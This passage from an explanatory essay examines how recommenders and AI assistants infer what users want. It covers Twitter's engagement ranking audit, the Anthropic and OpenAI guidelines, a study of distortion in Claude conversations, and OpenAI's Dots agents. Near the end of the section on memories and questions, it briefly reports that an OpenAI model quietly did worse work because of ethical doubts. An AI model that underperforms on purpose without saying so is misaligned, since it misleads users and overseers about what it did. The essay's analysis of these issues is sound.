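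This is a fair criticism of consultations that begin after the main decision. It is less convincing when applied to Innomake, because Raffer helped to lead the project and had his own reasons for wanting it to work. If even his involvement doesn't count, it is hard to see how designers could answer the objection. But one man with a visual impairment can't speak for everyone who has one, and he may project his own wishes onto other blind people.

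Sales would be some evidence of whether he had judged them correctly, but the Innomake system costs €3,200, so a blind person who doesn't buy it may prefer her cane or may not have the money.

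## Recommenders and AI assistants in use

Social media companies use a record of each person's clicks, replies and pauses to decide what to show them next, usually without asking what they want. This record gives the companies far more behaviour to go on than the makers of an expensive shoe have, since the shoemakers learn little from people who don't buy it.

### Ranking by engagement

In April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten ways a user might engage with them, such as replying or lingering for at least two minutes. According to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, systems like this treat engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it. A simple version gives each post a score:

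score = w₁ × P(reply) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(linger) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will respond in that way, and each w is the weight the company gives that response. The posts with the highest scores go to the top.

Suppose a woman's uncle posts false stories about vaccines. She likes none of them but replies to 40 per cent, so that her cousins won't believe him. She likes half of her sister's holiday photographs and replies to 5 per cent. If a recommender counts only likes and replies, and gives a reply three times the weight of a like, a post by her uncle scores 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and one by her sister scores 3 × 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.65, so the recommender shows her uncle's posts first.

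She has her own reason for replying to her uncle's posts, but she doesn't want to see more of them and would be delighted if he stopped posting. The company recognises that she acts with a purpose, but its formula allows for only one purpose. The formula also counts some behaviour that has no purpose, such as leaving a tweet on the screen while she answers the door.

### The Twitter audit

A feed may be full of angry posts only because its owner follows angry people. To separate the effect of Twitter's ranking from users' own choices, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together. For each tweet, they judged the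 author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets.

The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers varied:

| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

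The ranked tweets were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents (+0.24), and left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

Twitter's tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking. But the participants only slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, and they liked the ranked political tweets less than the newest ones. Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking fit what people did better than what they said they wanted, especially about politics.

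However, the two kinds of evidence come from different people, and nobody measured how long these 806 users would have spent on the tweets they rated. The users were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and judging about twenty tweets in a row may have tired them. The audit is good evidence of a mismatch in what Twitter showed people in early 2023, but the mismatch in political tweets was modest.

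### The case for watching what people do

Few users fill in surveys or press a "do not recommend" button, but all of them scroll, so a company that ignored behaviour would know almost nothing about most of its users. Behaviour can also correct a false impression of what people want. Studies found that viewers often reached extreme political channels on YouTube through subscriptions or links from other sites, although many observers had thought that YouTube's recommendations were leading them there.

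Ranking tweets by what people say they want has drawbacks too. Each participant had rated about twenty tweets, and Milli and colleagues made another feed from the ten that the participant most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it included fewer tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards opponents.

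This would be a fault if users ought to hear from their opponents. That is a reasonable civic standard, but users may not hold it, and a company that enforced it would not be assisting them. Milli and colleagues also tried a compromise, putting less hostile tweets first when a user had rated several equally. This applied an outside standard only where the user had expressed no preference, and it greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side.

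Other researchers combine the two kinds of evidence. One method counts passive behaviour, such as lingering, only as far as it predicts what users say they want. Another looks at whether people come back to the site later, on the theory that they return to things they value on reflection. The first method seems safer, because people also return out of habit. For example, the customers with locked accounts at the British betting firm presumably expected to come back and didn't want to.

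### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their assistants

Users of an AI assistant can at least say what they want, though few spell everything out. Two companies have published long documents on how their assistants should fill the gaps. Anthropic introduced the current constitution for its assistant, Claude, in January 2026. OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October.

In Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the company asks Claude to consider five things when it helps someone:

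- **Immediate desires.** Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, but someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new content.
- **Final goals.** A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs without necessarily fixing them.
- **Unstated standards.** The programmer presumably wants to keep using the same programming language.
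- **Autonomy.** If she wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should still try to fix it her way.
- **Wellbeing.** If she says that her boss will fire her unless the code works, Claude might consider whether to address her stress.

Most of these concern ends that the programmer already has. The rule about autonomy also gives her decision the kind of authority that Groll thought Bob's refusal of surgery should have, since Claude is to follow her decision even if it thinks the decision is a mistake. Wellbeing is different because it concerns what is good for her. Anthropic sees the danger in this and wants Claude to care about people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. It suggests drawing on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about what makes someone a good presence in another person's life.

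Users still need not share that standard, but few people would defend Anthropic's examples of bad influences, such as flattery and encouraging isolation. Anthropic also lets users settle some questions for themselves. Claude may let someone rely on it in ways that the person would endorse on reflection, so a man who just wants working code doesn't have to sit through a programming lesson.

In March 2026 OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity is its own goal, which it does not want its models to pursue autonomously. The models should follow instructions from the company, developers and users, in that order of authority. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the October version of the guidelines still includes values such as minimizing harm and acting with care, but that OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation.

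A model can be faithful to someone's intent without taking them literally. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI rejects both literal obedience and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that he may regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what he would decide on reflection as a decision he has already made.

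A model may well be right that the user would be calmer tomorrow. Telling him so is a good answer to the problem of the inner rational agent, because it gives him a chance to agree. Quietly holding back the email would override what he wants now in favor of what he might want tomorrow.

The companies therefore agree about most everyday requests. They differ more over how far the assistant should rely on its own values. Thezvi describes OpenAI's approach as based on rules and Anthropic's as based on character and virtue. Anthropic hopes that good judgement will handle unforeseen cases, but admits that relying on judgement makes behaviour harder to predict. A user whose idea of a good life differs from Claude's may prefer a rule she can read beforehand.

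Neither document describes exactly what users get. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow the new Model Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

### Memories, standing orders and questions

Assistants increasingly remember earlier conversations, which gives them more evidence about a person and more chances to misuse it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user is comparing job offers. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the model may use priorities the user mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it shows him these assumptions and lets him correct them. For example, if his children have since left home, he may now care more about the salary.

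In another example, a user asks the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse, then asks for a chocolate lava cake. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model should check with him once and order the cake if he confirms, but it should order cupcakes for his child's class without asking. The model can tell these cases apart only by using his reason for the rule. He was worried about buying on impulse, and cupcakes for a class are unlikely to be an impulse purchase.

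Thezvi thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly than OpenAI's rule allows. That seems right for someone who has thought about it and asks for a stricter rule, much as Fahmy's smoker could have accepted a friend's offer to hide her cigarettes. Under OpenAI's rule, the later instruction overrides the earlier one, which protects people who have changed their minds but gives less help to those who fear they will.

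An assistant that isn't sure what someone wants can ask, guess, or cover several possibilities, as when it offers a list of words that mean "happy". Anthropic tells Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. A simple rule for when a question is worth the trouble is:

ask if q × m > c

Here q is the probability that the best guess is wrong, m is the loss from a wrong guess, and c is the burden of asking the question. Suppose a question takes ten seconds of the user's time. If a wrong synonym wastes five seconds, even a guess with a 50 per cent chance of being wrong wastes only 2.5 seconds on average, so the assistant should guess. If a wrong dinner order wastes an hour, a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong wastes 180 seconds on average, so the assistant should ask.

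But the assistant has to estimate q itself. If it overestimates how well it knows the user, like the host who was too sure her guests wanted the view, it will set q too low and skip the questions that would have corrected the mistake.

People also need to know when an assistant is not really trying to help them. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done some work worse without saying so, and that this was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to refuse as a conscientious objector, even when the request comes from Anthropic. A person who gets an open refusal can argue or find other help, but someone who gets deliberately poor work may conclude that the task was too hard.

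### What happens in real conversations

An assistant can do what a user asks and still leave her with less of a view of her own. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic or other research groups. They used Claude models to classify the conversations so they didn't have to read them.

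The researchers looked for three kinds of distortion, which Anthropic illustrates with a woman thinking about changing jobs. Claude might give her false ideas about which jobs would suit her. It might lead her to put titles and pay above the creative work she actually values. Or it might draft a cover letter that leaves out her real motives, and she might send it unchanged.

Sharma and colleagues are concerned with reliance that leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit her own values. They don't count every kind of reliance as a loss. Someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost a skill, but can still get where she wants to go.

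A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer still. When they included moderate cases of any kind, the rate depended heavily on the subject:

| Subject of conversation | Moderate or severe potential for distortion |
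|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Society and culture | about 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| Software development | under 1% |

This pattern makes sense because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but a woman who asks Claude whether her boyfriend is a narcissist has no similar way to check the answer, and Claude has heard only her side.

In some conversations about relationships, users repeatedly asked what to say and sent Claude's words with little or no change. Claude wrote complete romantic messages, including emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before replying. Users sometimes later regretted sending a message, saying "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations and had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent.

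Both figures may be too low, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell Claude. The figures for potential distortion could be too high, since a shy man who asks for a love letter and copies it out may mean every word. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's over 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the classifier is less precise than that figure suggests. A "severe" rating counts as close even when a human would have said "moderate".

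Among the conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings could therefore repeat the mistake of ranking by clicks. Although a thumbs-up looks more like a considered opinion than a click does, it records whether the user is pleased with an answer at the time. For example, a user may well be pleased to hear that all her exes were toxic, whether or not they were.

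It might also reflect a sincere wish to hand over a decision, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. To tell the difference, a company could ask users again some weeks later, after they have sent the message or left the boyfriend. This would work less well if the conversations had changed the users' own standards. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but users whose judgements were distorted in this way would also be the least likely to notice anything to regret.

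### Agents that act before anyone asks

People who ask an assistant for a message start the conversation themselves, but OpenAI promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that its Dots will "find ways to help before you ask". Dots are personal agents that keep working in the background. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 and opened them in December to subscribers who pay $20 a month.

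For instance, a Dot may notice that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, requests a refund. She never asked for this, but the Dot is assisting her, because she surely wants the $300 back even when she isn't thinking about it.

In other examples, the assistant would need to know more about the person. OpenAI suggests that a Dot could help someone start a small business and then keep looking for new customers as the business grows. A woman who makes furniture at weekends may welcome this, or she may already have as many orders as she enjoys filling. Her emails would show that she answers every customer promptly, but she might do that whether or not she wants more customers.

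An agent that makes a mistake like this could buy something or send a message that the user can't take back. OpenAI limits this risk by having users approve every purchase. A Dot doing research that nobody has assigned can only read, so it can't send messages or change anything in the user's apps, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. So a wrong guess made in the background should reach the user as a suggestion first.

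The risk of projecting goals is greater once a user has given an agent a task or a general permission. OpenAI says Dots have become less likely to ask for permission they already have, which saves people from tiresome questions. But people give permission with particular cases in mind. A man who lets his agent accept lunch invitations from colleagues may not have considered the colleague he is trying to avoid.

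OpenAI's Model Spec deals with some of these cases by setting limits in advance. Before booking a business trip to London, the model should agree on terms with the user, such as a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. It may not exceed those limits, even if doing so would serve the user's interests. In another example from Clubic, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee.

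Approval is a weaker safeguard when the agent has already narrowed the options. Someone who asks a Dot to watch for flats sees the ones it picks, and she can turn them all down. But if it leaves out a flat with a garden for being slightly over her budget, she doesn't know to object. The choice architects in Cologne had the same power over strangers, though she chose to use the agent and can also search for herself.

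Users may also have trouble correcting what an agent has learned about them. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that people can tell a Dot not to use a piece of information but can't delete individual memories. To clear everything it has retained about them, they have to delete the Dot. A new activity view lists what the Dot is working on and lets users stop tasks. A woman who gave up running after an injury could use it to stop a search for races. But she may have to stop the next search too, unless the agent also tells her that it still assumes she is training for a race.
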